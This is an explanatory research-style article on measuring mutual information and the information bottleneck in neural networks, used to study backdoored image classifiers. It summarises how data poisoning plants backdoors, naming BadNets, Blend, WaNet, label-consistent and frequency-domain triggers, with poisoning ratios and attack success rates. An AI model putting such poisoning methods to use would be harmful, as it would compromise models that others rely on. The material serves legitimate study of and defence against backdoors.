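# Estimating mutual information in neural networks to study how they treat backdoored samples

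## Backdoor attacks, mutual information and the information bottleneck

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a neural network's training so that the network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which pass the pixel values of a picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for every class. The list that a hidden layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input, written T.

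A backdoored network uses the same layers to recognise both objects and the trigger. When an image contains both, its representation might hold information about both or only one. Mutual information can be used to measure how much it holds about each. Only a handful of studies have measured mutual information in backdoored networks, mostly in image models. One of these, *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tracked six attacks throughout training.

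### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the earliest attack of this kind in *BadNets*. They worked first with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, added one or a few bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels, and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. In one version, the false label was the next digit up. That network misread 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for a network without a backdoor, so a buyer who tested it only on clean images would find nothing wrong. It gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of digits with the added pixels. The same method worked on street signs. When Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with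 95% confidence.

Most later attacks follow the same steps. The attacker chooses a target class and a trigger, selects some of the training images, applies the trigger to them and changes their labels to the target class. Whoever then trains a network on the data unknowingly builds in the backdoor. The poisoning ratio is the share of the training set the attacker has altered. Liu and colleagues mostly used 10%, taken evenly from all classes and relabelled to class 0, but attacks can succeed with far less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added only 115 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000, and the network identified more than 80% of triggered faces as the target person.

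That last figure is an attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only test images from other classes, because the network would assign images of the target class to that class even without a backdoor.

Attacks that relabel poisoned images are called dirty-label attacks. The wrong labels are obvious to anyone who checks them, as when a picture of a truck is labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues showed that such attacks are also easy to detect with a simple classifier. They trained one on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to score how well each image fitted its label in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. Of the 300 images that fitted their labels worst, about 20 were poisoned.

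A clean-label attack avoids the problem by placing the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Adding the trigger alone works poorly. Turner and colleagues tried it with each class of their dataset as the target, and even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, only one class passed 50% attack success. The network can classify a bird, for example, by its appearance, without relying on a patch in the corner. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify by applying an adversarial perturbation before adding the trigger. This is a small change to the pixels, calculated to confuse a separately trained classifier, that leaves the image looking like a bird to a person. With the usual cues weakened, the network relies on the trigger instead. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks still tend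 to need more poisoned samples and to succeed less often. Their poisoning ratios are also measured as a share of the target class, so in a dataset with ten equal classes, a clean-label ratio of 25% amounts to 2.5% of the whole training set.

Liu and colleagues compared six attacks, which differ mainly in what they do to the image:

- BadNets overwrites a small fixed patch, usually in a corner.
- Blend lays a second picture faintly over the whole image, so that each new pixel is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original value, k the overlay and α a small weight.
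- Adap-Blend, a variant of Blend by Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, cuts the overlay into 16 pieces, puts a random half of them on each poisoned image at a lower opacity, and leaves half of the triggered images with their true labels.
- WaNet, the work of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth field, which shifts existing pixels and adds no new content.
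- The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, LC for short, combines an adversarial perturbation with a patch repeated in all four corners, on images of the target class only.
- FTrojan, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, alters a middle and a high frequency in the colour channels, which comes out as tiny changes scattered across the entire image.

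### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. For a variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, a fair die has an entropy of ln 6 = 1.792 nats, and a die that always lands on six has an entropy of zero.

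Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If we know only whether the die roll is odd or even, three faces are still equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty is ln 3 = 1.099 nats.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For the die, the mutual information is 1.792 − 1.099 = 0.693 nats. This equals the entropy of a fair coin because the report has two equally likely forms. Mutual information is symmetric, so the face of the die carries as much information about the report as the report carries about the face. It is zero when the two variables are independent and cannot exceed the entropy of either.

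The data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information about the source. If X influences Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose the person who hears "odd" or "even" passes the word on to a third person and gets it wrong one time in ten. The third person then has 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats of information about the roll, and cannot recover the rest by processing the message further.

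### A worked example: trigger and label in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. Take the dirty-label attack that Liu and colleagues used, in which 10% of each class receives the trigger and the label 0. Let B be 1 for an image with the trigger and 0 for one without, and let Y be the label in the poisoned training set. The counts are these:

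| | Label 0 | Each of the other nine labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger | 4,500 | 4,500 | 45,000 |
| With trigger | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 4,500 | 50,000 |

One image in ten carries the trigger, so

H(B) = −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325 nats.

Label 0 now covers 9,500 images, or P(Y=0) = 0.19, and each other label has a share of 0.09. The entropy of the label is therefore

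H(Y) = −0.19 ln 0.19 − 9 × 0.09 ln 0.09 = 2.266 nats,

slightly below the ln 10 = 2.303 nats of the original, balanced dataset. Now suppose B is known. If the trigger is present, the label is certainly 0 and no uncertainty remains. If it is absent, which happens nine times in ten, all ten labels are equally likely. Hence

H(Y|B) = 0.9 × ln 10 = 2.072 nats,

and the mutual information is

I(B;Y) = 2.266 − 2.072 = 0.194 nats.

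So knowing whether an image has the trigger removes, on average, about 9% of the uncertainty about its label. This average is low, even though the trigger completely determines the label, because nine in ten images don't have the trigger. For those images, the gain is only 0.03 nats. For an image with the trigger, the probability of label 0 rises from 0.19 to 1, a gain of ln(1/0.19) = 1.66 nats. I(B;Y) can therefore be small even when a backdoor is very effective. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, for example, the same calculation gives just 0.023 nats, although the trigger still completely determines the label.

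The figure of 0.194 nats also depends only on the dataset, so it can serve as a known value for checking an estimator, as it did for Liu and colleagues. It does not show what a network will do with the trigger. If an attacker poisons a quarter of class 0 and leaves all labels correct, I(B;Y) is 0.061 nats, with or without an adversarial perturbation of the images. Turner and colleagues found that the attack mostly fails without the perturbation and works with it. The network comes to rely on the trigger only when the images are perturbed, although I(B;Y) is the same in both cases, so detecting the difference requires measuring something inside the network.

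### The information bottleneck and the information plane

The usual framework for such measurements comes from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), which proposes compressing a signal while keeping the information relevant to a chosen second variable. In the paper's speech example, a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave but keeps all the information about the words. If the second variable is instead the speaker's identity, the transcript is a poor summary, and a good one must keep other features of the sound.

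In the notation used for networks, X is the input, Y the label and T the representation. The information bottleneck objective is to choose T so as to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. When β is zero, the best choice is to map every input to the same point. As β grows, the best representation keeps more of the detail that is relevant to Y.

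For the die, let X be the face and Y whether it is odd or even. The aim is to minimize the information stored about X minus β times the information stored about Y. Storing the exact face gives 1.792 − 0.693β nats. Storing only "odd" or "even" gives 0.693 − 0.693β, which is lower at any β. Storing nothing gives 0, which is the lowest of the three only while β is below 1. The odd-or-even representation is ideal in this theory because it contains everything in the input that helps to predict the label and no more.

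Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied these ideas to networks during training. They treated each layer as a single variable T. Each layer receives its input only from the previous one, so by the data processing inequality, neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) can increase from one layer to the next. They plotted each layer as a point in the information plane, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. During training, each layer traces a path across this plane, moving up when it gains information about the label and left when it loses information about the input.

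Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used networks that were tiny by present standards, with up to seven hidden layers of at most 12 units each. Each input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible patterns, which the networks had to sort into two classes. To obtain probabilities, they divided the range of each unit's activation into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They repeated the procedure from 50 random starting points.

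They reported two phases of training. In the first, a short phase they called fitting, the layers gained information about the label. In the second, a much longer phase they called compression, I(X;T) fell while the training error stayed low. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the network on small random batches of data. They believed compression was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting, or memorising training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. Researchers dispute whether networks in general compress in this sense, and Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, found the published evidence conflicting. The two-phase picture has still shaped the work on backdoors, where Liu and colleagues divide training into stages around the peak of I(X;T).

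The mutual information I(X;T) depends on which inputs one can distinguish using the representation T, but not on which features distinguish them. As Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby point out, any reversible recoding of T leaves I(X;T) unchanged. Two representations can therefore have equal values of I(X;T) when one preserves the shapes of objects and the other preserves the texture of the background.

### Original content or trigger alone

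When a photograph of a truck is given the trigger and the label 0, its label no longer depends on what the picture shows. Under the information bottleneck, the truck is then irrelevant, and the most compressed representation that still predicts the label would record only the presence of the trigger. However, ordinary training rewards correct labels without penalizing surplus information, and the same layers must still extract the features of trucks from clean images. The theory alone therefore does not determine whether the layers keep information about the truck when the trigger is present.

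Qi and colleagues describe two proposed explanations for why triggered images often cluster apart from clean ones inside a network. In the first, the network learns a separate shortcut for triggered images that relies on the trigger alone and ignores the objects in them. In the second, the trigger produces a signal strong enough to outweigh the object's features, which may still be present. Both lead to the same prediction, label 0, so the attack success rate cannot distinguish them. Liu and colleagues use one explanation or the other to interpret their measurements, depending on the attack.

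The two outcomes should differ in I(X;T) computed over triggered images only. If the network maps all of these images to a single point, the value is zero. In the CIFAR-10 example, the triggered images come in equal numbers from the ten source classes, so if the source class can be recovered from T without error, I(X;T) must be at least ln 10 = 2.303 nats. A value that high does not prove that the class can be recovered, since the information could also be about backgrounds or lighting. Within that limit, the measurements are meant to establish whether the last hidden layer still represents the truck in a triggered truck image, or only the trigger.

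## What I(X;T) means in a deterministic network, and what added noise changes

I(X;T) over triggered images is exactly zero only if the network gives all of them exactly the same representation. Two photographs with the same trigger still differ in thousands of pixels, and some trace of that difference almost always reaches the hidden layers. Even a tiny trace contributes in full to the mutual information. The exact value of I(X;T) therefore cannot show whether a network still represents the truck in a triggered truck image. The finite, changing values in published studies mostly come from rounding the activations or adding noise to them, and they depend on how coarse the rounding is or how strong the noise is.

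### Infinite, or fixed by the size of the dataset

An ordinary trained network is deterministic. The same image always produces the same activations, so T = f(X) for a fixed function f. I(X;T) then depends on how one describes the inputs.

Suppose an activation copies a continuous input spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first decimal digit of the activation provides ln 10 = 2.303 nats about the input, and each further digit adds the same amount. An exact value has infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is infinite. Geiger notes that this result holds for many common activation functions, the functions that units apply to their summed inputs. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but Geiger considers it appropriate to treat images as continuous because there are so many possible images.

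Alternatively, one can treat the dataset as if it contained every image there is. X is then one of n images, each with probability 1/n, and H(X) = ln n. If every image produces different activations, T identifies the image and leaves no uncertainty about it, so

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = ln n − 0 = ln n.

For the 5,000 triggered training images in the CIFAR-10 example, this is 8.52 nats. A network with a working backdoor and an untrained network with random weights both have this value. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that networks with strictly increasing activation functions map distinct inputs to distinct values of T for all but a negligible set of weights. These networks can store information about the input in arbitrarily fine variations of T, even when later layers have fewer units.

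The same problem affects I(T;Y). If T identifies the image, it also identifies the image's label, so in the poisoned CIFAR-10 training set I(T;Y) equals H(Y), or 2.266 nats, before training.

### Why binning gives a changing number

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained changing values because they sorted the activations into bins. With 30 bins for each of two units, for example, there are 900 cells. The binned representation records only which cell an image falls into, so two images in the same cell count as identical. In a deterministic network, the mutual information between the input and the binned representation equals the entropy of the distribution of images across cells, which we can calculate by counting the images in each cell.

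Take 5,000 images again, and suppose each cell is large enough to hold a whole cluster but too small to hold two:

| Arrangement of the representations | Exact I(X;T) | Binned value |
|---|---|---|
| Every image in its own cell | 8.52 nats | 8.52 nats |
| Ten tight clusters of 500 images | 8.52 nats | 2.30 nats |
| One tight cluster | 8.52 nats | 0 nats |

The binned value falls as the representations move closer together, while the exact value stays the same. Binning therefore tracks geometric compression, which can happen when representations form clusters or when they all shrink towards zero and occupy fewer cells. As Geiger points out, scaling down every activation has the same effect as widening the bins. The next layer could undo this by using larger weights, so shrinkage alone need not hurt the network's performance.

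The experimenter chooses the bin width, and this choice strongly affects the estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network with several widths. As the bins narrowed, the estimates at every stage of training approached ln 4,096 = 8.32 nats, the entropy of the full set of inputs. The true mutual information could not have changed during training, so Goldfeld and colleagues attributed the rises and falls in the earlier work to estimation error.

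In wide layers, binning can miss clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits and gave each unit only two bins. A layer of 128 units then has 2^128 cells, so almost all of the 10,000 validation images fell into different cells, and the binned estimate stayed near ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats for all layers throughout training. Yet in the later layers, images of the same class were clearly closer together than images of different classes, and when they binned the units of the third layer one at a time, the entropy of most units fell during training.

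Narrow layers have few cells, which caps the binned value. Geiger describes a network in which a two-unit layer fed a twelve-unit layer, and the binned value was lower in the two-unit layer throughout training. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase from one layer to the next for mutual information itself, but binned values need not obey it.

### Making noise part of the network

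Goldfeld and colleagues proposed changing the network so that I(X;T) becomes finite and depends on the weights. They add random noise to the output of every hidden unit:

T = f(X) + Z,

where Z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise is present during training, and each layer passes its noisy values on to the next. Differences much smaller than σ are therefore hard to detect both for the person measuring T and for the rest of the network. If a researcher adds noise only for the measurement, the later layers still receive exact activations, and may use differences that the noise hides from the researcher.

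A noisy network can stand in for an ordinary one only if the two behave similarly. On MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues' network averaged 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 50 at σ = 0.05 and 51 at σ = 0.1, but 86 at σ = 0.2 and 2,200 at σ = 0.5. Its tanh activation function keeps every activation between −1 and 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 is large relative to that range. At low noise levels, the representations also remained similar to those of the ordinary network.

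Goldfeld and colleagues would ideally choose the noise level σ that gives the best performance on new data, but they sometimes used more noise because low noise requires more samples for an accurate estimate. For one set of curves, their worst-case theory required 4 billion samples to keep the error to about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million, after checking that more made no difference.

### Reading the layer as a noisy channel

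Goldfeld and colleagues compare a noisy layer to a communication channel. The network sends the point f(X), the noise moves it, and a receiver tries to identify the original image. I(X;T) is the amount of information that gets through, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters the receiver can tell apart. Ten equally common clusters give ln 10 = 2.30 nats if each cluster is much narrower than the noise's standard deviation σ and the gaps between clusters are much wider than σ. If all the points fall in one such narrow cluster, I(X;T) is almost zero.

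For triggered images, a value near zero would mean that they are nearly indistinguishable at that noise level. Triggered trucks and triggered birds could still differ slightly in the same network without noise.

The noise level affects the result even when the network stays the same. For a single activation with a Gaussian distribution and variance v,

I(X;T) = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²).

With v = 1 and σ = 0.4, this is ½ ln 7.25 = 0.99 nats. With σ = 0.2, it is ½ ln 26 = 1.63 nats, although the network has learned nothing more. In a layer of 100 such independent activations, halving the noise would add 64 nats. Doubling all the activations has the same effect as halving σ, so one network can have a higher estimate than another just because its activations are larger. Any comparison between backdoored networks, or between noise levels within one network, has to account for both the noise level and the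 scale of the activations.

Changing σ can reverse the trend in I(X;T) during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed this with one tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 share a label, and 3 has a different one. The unit starts with a weight of zero, so all four inputs produce the same output and I(X;T) is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs separate. If all four were fully distinguishable, I(X;T) would be ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Later, the three outputs with the same label converge at the lower end of the tanh range. The outputs then form a cluster of three and a cluster of one, which gives an entropy of 0.56 nats. At σ = 0.01, I(X;T) therefore rose and then fell. With more noise, the three inputs that share a label were never distinguishable from one another, so I(X;T) only rose, as the outputs for the two labels moved apart.

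Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same effect in a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. At σ = 0.005, I(X;T) fell as clusters formed. At σ = 0.01 the clusters still formed, but I(X;T) hardly fell.

### The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claim that compression happens, that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes it, and that it helps networks perform well on new data. Each claim could be true even if the next were false, and researchers have tested them separately.

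*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known challenge to the first claim. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), Saxe and colleagues found compression only with activation functions that saturate at both ends, such as tanh. When they retrained the same network with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, it classified about as well but showed no compression. Growing weights push tanh activations towards −1 and 1, where they collect in a few bins. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so growing weights spread them over more bins.

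Several groups replied with other estimators. According to Geiger, Chelombiev and colleagues adapted the bins to each layer at each stage of training, and found compression in some ReLU networks but not on average. Noshad and colleagues combined binning with random hashing, and found compression with both ReLU and tanh. Saxe and colleagues reproduced their original result with two further methods. Geiger argues that such findings conflict only if they come from the same estimator, because different estimators measure different things even when the plots have the same axis labels.

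Noisy networks avoid part of this problem, since their mutual information is finite and can change. Goldfeld and colleagues used them to show that saturation is neither necessary nor sufficient for compression. In a two-unit example with leaky ReLU, which never saturates, inputs clustered and I(X;T) fell. In a tanh network, they could almost eliminate compression with a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most units from saturating and prevented tight clusters. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) applied the noisy-network method to a convolutional network on MNIST and found several alternating periods of fitting and compression. To make the estimate feasible, they first reduced the data with an autoencoder, a network that turns each input into a few numbers from which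 it can be rebuilt. They also proved that even the linear autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error can discard all the information the data contain about another variable, which is a concern for triggers that change an image only slightly.

Geiger reports that Saxe and colleagues also observed compression when they computed each update from the whole training set, which removes the randomness of small batches. Compression therefore does not require the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, though that randomness may strengthen compression in some layers.

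Most of the evidence also suggests that compression does not improve performance. In Goldfeld and colleagues' tanh network, the loss on test data began to rise after about 3,200 passes through the training data, while the last layers were still compressing. The version with the orthonormality penalty had almost no compression and no such rise in loss, and it classified 98% of the test data correctly, compared with 97% for the original. Saxe and colleagues found compression in a tanh network that was strongly overfitting. However, Geiger cites two groups who found that networks performed better when the output layer, which holds the class probabilities, was more compressed. This is plausible because a network produces fewer distinct patterns of probabilities as it becomes more confident.

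Geiger's review covered 20 studies. Six reported compression, five found none and nine had mixed results. Six of the 20 argued against a causal link between compression and performance. Geiger concluded that most of the reported compression is compatible with geometric compression, and that compression in deterministic networks cannot be a loss of information about the input. Goldfeld and colleagues call clustering the phenomenon of real interest. Geiger is more cautious about its importance, because Goldfeld and colleagues' own penalized network performed well without clustering.

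### Binary networks, where mutual information is finite

Another way to avoid infinite values is to use networks with discrete activations. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of d such units has 2^d possible patterns, so I(X;T) is at most d ln 2, or 6.93 nats for ten units. Because the networks are deterministic, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the patterns and can be estimated without choosing a bin width or a noise level.

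Even when I(X;T) is finite, it can be hard to estimate. Nothnagel and Geiger used the simplest method, which counts how often each pattern occurs and inserts the frequencies into the entropy formula. If there are more possible patterns than images, most patterns never occur and the estimate is too low. To show this, they drew 1,000 samples of random binary vectors with known entropy. The estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about seven digits, and for longer vectors it levelled off at ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats. For comparison, the true entropy of 20 fair random binary digits is 13.86 nats.

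The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that about 800 samples are enough for layers of up to seven units, and 10,000 for layers of up to ten. Much of the earlier work falls outside these limits. Raj and colleagues measured binary layers of 20 units, which have over a million patterns, with at most 60,000 images. Another study used a layer of eight units with 8-bit activations, for which a reliable estimate would take about 10^35 samples.

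Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments three times each, training 375 networks for 3,000 passes through the data. They used Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's synthetic data, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They measured compression as the drop from the highest value of I(X;T) during training to its average over the last 50 passes, divided by the highest value.

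Compression was common, with I(X;T) ending at least 25% below its peak in a large majority of experiments. In one MNIST network it ended slightly above ln 10 = 2.30 nats, which suggests that the last layer had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. That network classified 96.8% of the validation images correctly.

However, compressed representations did not reliably perform better. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated rank correlations between final I(X;T) and accuracy for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. In twelve, higher I(X;T) went with significantly higher accuracy, so compression went with worse performance. Four showed a significant correlation in the opposite direction, and three showed no significant correlation. Two of the twelve involved layers slightly too wide for a reliable estimate. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that I(X;T) falls both when a layer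 discards irrelevant detail and when it loses information it needs for the task, as happens when weight decay is too strong.

These results support the original two-phase picture less than the frequency of compression might suggest. The compression measure is positive whenever I(X;T) ends below its peak, even if it is rising again at the end. In the three networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted in detail, I(X;T) peaked at the first measurement because random initial weights produce a wide variety of binary patterns, so there was no initial rise before compression. Nguyen and Choi had earlier calculated I(X;T) exactly in binary networks whose units switch on at random with a learned probability. Geiger reports that it rose throughout training in those networks. Nothnagel and Geiger also studied only layers of about ten binary units, whereas the last hidden layer of an image classifier often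 has hundreds of real-valued ones.

### Other measures

Some recent work keeps the information plane but relaxes the claim to measure true mutual information. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, studied large language models with a soft form of binning. They scaled each activation vector to length one, compared its direction with a set of random reference directions, and divided it among them according to similarity. The scaling removes differences in length, so shrinking activations can no longer look like compression, but clustering in direction still can. Instead of the whole input, they used sequences of one to four tokens (words or parts of words).

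In the OLMo2 family of open language models, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions first gained information about the text to come and then lost information about the preceding text. The 1-billion-parameter version showed no comparable second phase. Across 47 models, those with more information about the output per unit of information about the input tended to do better on benchmarks (correlation 0.52). Conklin and colleagues present their values as comparisons on a fixed sample of text and do not claim to estimate the true entropy.

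Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replace I(X;T) with a different quantity. Their theory is based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. Suppose the output is 1 when two random binary digits differ and 0 when they match. Either digit alone reveals nothing about the output, but together they determine it. For N input features, the new complexity term is

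(1/2N) Σ [I(X^i;Q) + I(X^−i;Q)],

where X^i is one feature, X^−i is all the others, and Q is a version of the output weighted towards correct predictions. If the predictions are perfect, Q is simply the output. The term is then zero for the two-digit example. For an output that merely copies the first digit, it is ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats, even though the whole input shares ln 2 nats with the output in both cases.

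Westphal and colleagues found compression with this measure for five activation functions, including ReLU, but with the standard measure they found it only for tanh. They relied mainly on binning, and for CIFAR-10 they first reduced each image to 50 numbers. The new term relates the input to the output, so it also does not show what a particular hidden layer has kept. Armano's *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) makes a more abstract proposal that assumes discrete variables from the start.

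Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, instead of estimating mutual information. A convolutional layer processes its input in small patches. For each layer, they collected 40,000 patches, passed them through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the originals from the outputs. They then computed R², the share of variance the decoder recovered on 8,000 new patches, where 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

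Spiridonov and colleagues tested nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In seven of them, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, excluding layers that process one pixel position at a time. R² depended strongly on how many independent directions of variation the patches had relative to the number of output channels. Training had a small and inconsistent effect. After they added four networks trained on smaller images, average recoverability was lower with trained than with random weights in 10 of the 13 networks, and higher in the other three.

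An advantage of R² is that small differences in T do not automatically count as complete information, but it depends on the decoder and is not a substitute for mutual information. Spiridonov and colleagues had to add noise to compare the two, because without it the exact mutual information would have been the same for every deterministic encoder of their discrete test patches. In a multilayer Gaussian model, the trained filters sometimes carried less information than random ones but allowed a better reconstruction. R² gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, whereas mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise. A faint trigger adds little to the variance of an image, so a layer could lose it entirely with almost no change in R². The method also reconstructs the input to each layer separately, so a high R² in the last layer does not mean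 that the original photograph can be recovered there.

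## How the estimators work

Adding noise gives I(X;T) a finite value, but nobody can read that value off the network. A researcher has only a limited number of pairs (x, t), each consisting of an image and the activations it produced, and must estimate the mutual information from them. The quantity to estimate is an average over such pairs,

I(X;T) = E[ ln( p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ) ],

where E stands for the average. The ratio compares how often x and t occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. For unrelated variables the ratio is always 1, so its logarithm is 0.

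The probabilities in the ratio are unknown, and the variables have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, one of the networks that Liu and colleagues studied, has 512 units. The older estimators count samples or measure the distances between them, while the newer ones train a second network to recognise which x and t belong together.

### Binning

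Dividing the ranges of both x and t into bins gives a grid of cells. If n_ij of the N pairs fall into the cell in column i and row j, and the column and row contain n_i and n_j pairs in total, the estimate is

I ≈ Σ (n_ij/N) ln( N n_ij / (n_i n_j) ).

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, distinguish two errors in this formula. The first comes from replacing exact values with cells, which usually lowers the estimate, and the second comes from replacing probabilities with counts. Because the formula can never give a negative result, any chance unevenness in the counts pushes the estimate for unrelated variables above zero. Narrower cells reduce the first error but increase the second. The estimate reaches the true value only if the number of samples grows much faster than the number of cells.

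A small example shows how large the two errors can be. Suppose that one number x, such as average brightness, describes each of eight images, and that a hidden unit responds to each image with an activation t:

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| t | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

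A coarse grid splits both ranges at 0.5. Three of the four darker images then have a low activation, and three of the four brighter ones have a high activation. The estimate is

0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 = 0.131 nats.

If a fine grid splits both ranges into ten intervals, every image is alone in its row and column, so every ratio equals 8 and the estimate is ln 8 = 2.079 nats. Randomly shuffling the activations among the images would not change the estimate, so at this resolution it shows nothing about the relationship between x and t.

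The user chooses the number, width and position of the bins. Some methods adapt the widths so the occupied cells contain similar numbers of samples. Kraskov and colleagues consider these methods much better than fixed bins, although both kinds of error remain.

### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate replaces the cells with smooth bumps. It places a bump k, usually a Gaussian, on every sample and averages them:

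p̂(t) = (1/N) Σ_j k(t − t_j).

The user does the same for x and for the pairs (x, t), puts the three densities into the ratio, and averages its logarithm over the samples. The main setting is the width of the bumps. Wide bumps blur the relationship and lower the estimate. Very narrow bumps raise the estimate because they leave every pair on its own peak, much as the fine grid did. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this kind need very little computation but break down easily in high dimensions.

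Noisy networks offer a shortcut. If Gaussian noise enters only at the layer being measured, the experimenter already knows p(t|x): it is a Gaussian centred on the noiseless activations for x, with the standard deviation σ of the noise. The bump width is then part of the network's definition, and there is no need to model the images at all. The estimate becomes

I ≈ (1/N) Σ_i ln( p(t_i|x_i) / ((1/N) Σ_j p(t_i|x_j)) ).

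The denominator is the average density at t_i over all the images in the sample. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that this estimate is too low on average, because the denominator includes image i itself. Leaving image i out and dividing by N − 1 gives an estimate that is too high on average.

A wide gap between the upper and lower versions means that the sample is too small for the noise level. If 5,000 images are so far apart that the noise never makes one look like another, the lower version levels off at ln 5,000 = 8.52 nats, while the upper one can be very large. The shortcut also fails when earlier layers are noisy, as they were in the networks of Liu and colleagues, because p(t|x) is then no longer a single Gaussian.

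### Nearest neighbours

A single fixed width is often too coarse where samples are dense or too fine where they are sparse. The Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger (KSG) estimator instead adapts the width to the distance between neighbouring samples. It works in three steps.

1. For each pair i, find its k-th nearest neighbour among the other pairs. The distance between two pairs is either their distance in x or their distance in t, whichever is larger. Call the distance to the k-th neighbour d_i.
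2. Count the other samples whose x value is strictly closer than d_i, whatever their t value. Call this number n_x. Count the samples whose t value is strictly closer than d_i in the same way, and call the number n_t.
3. Compute

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_t + 1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number m it equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1) − 0.577, which is close to ln m when m is large.

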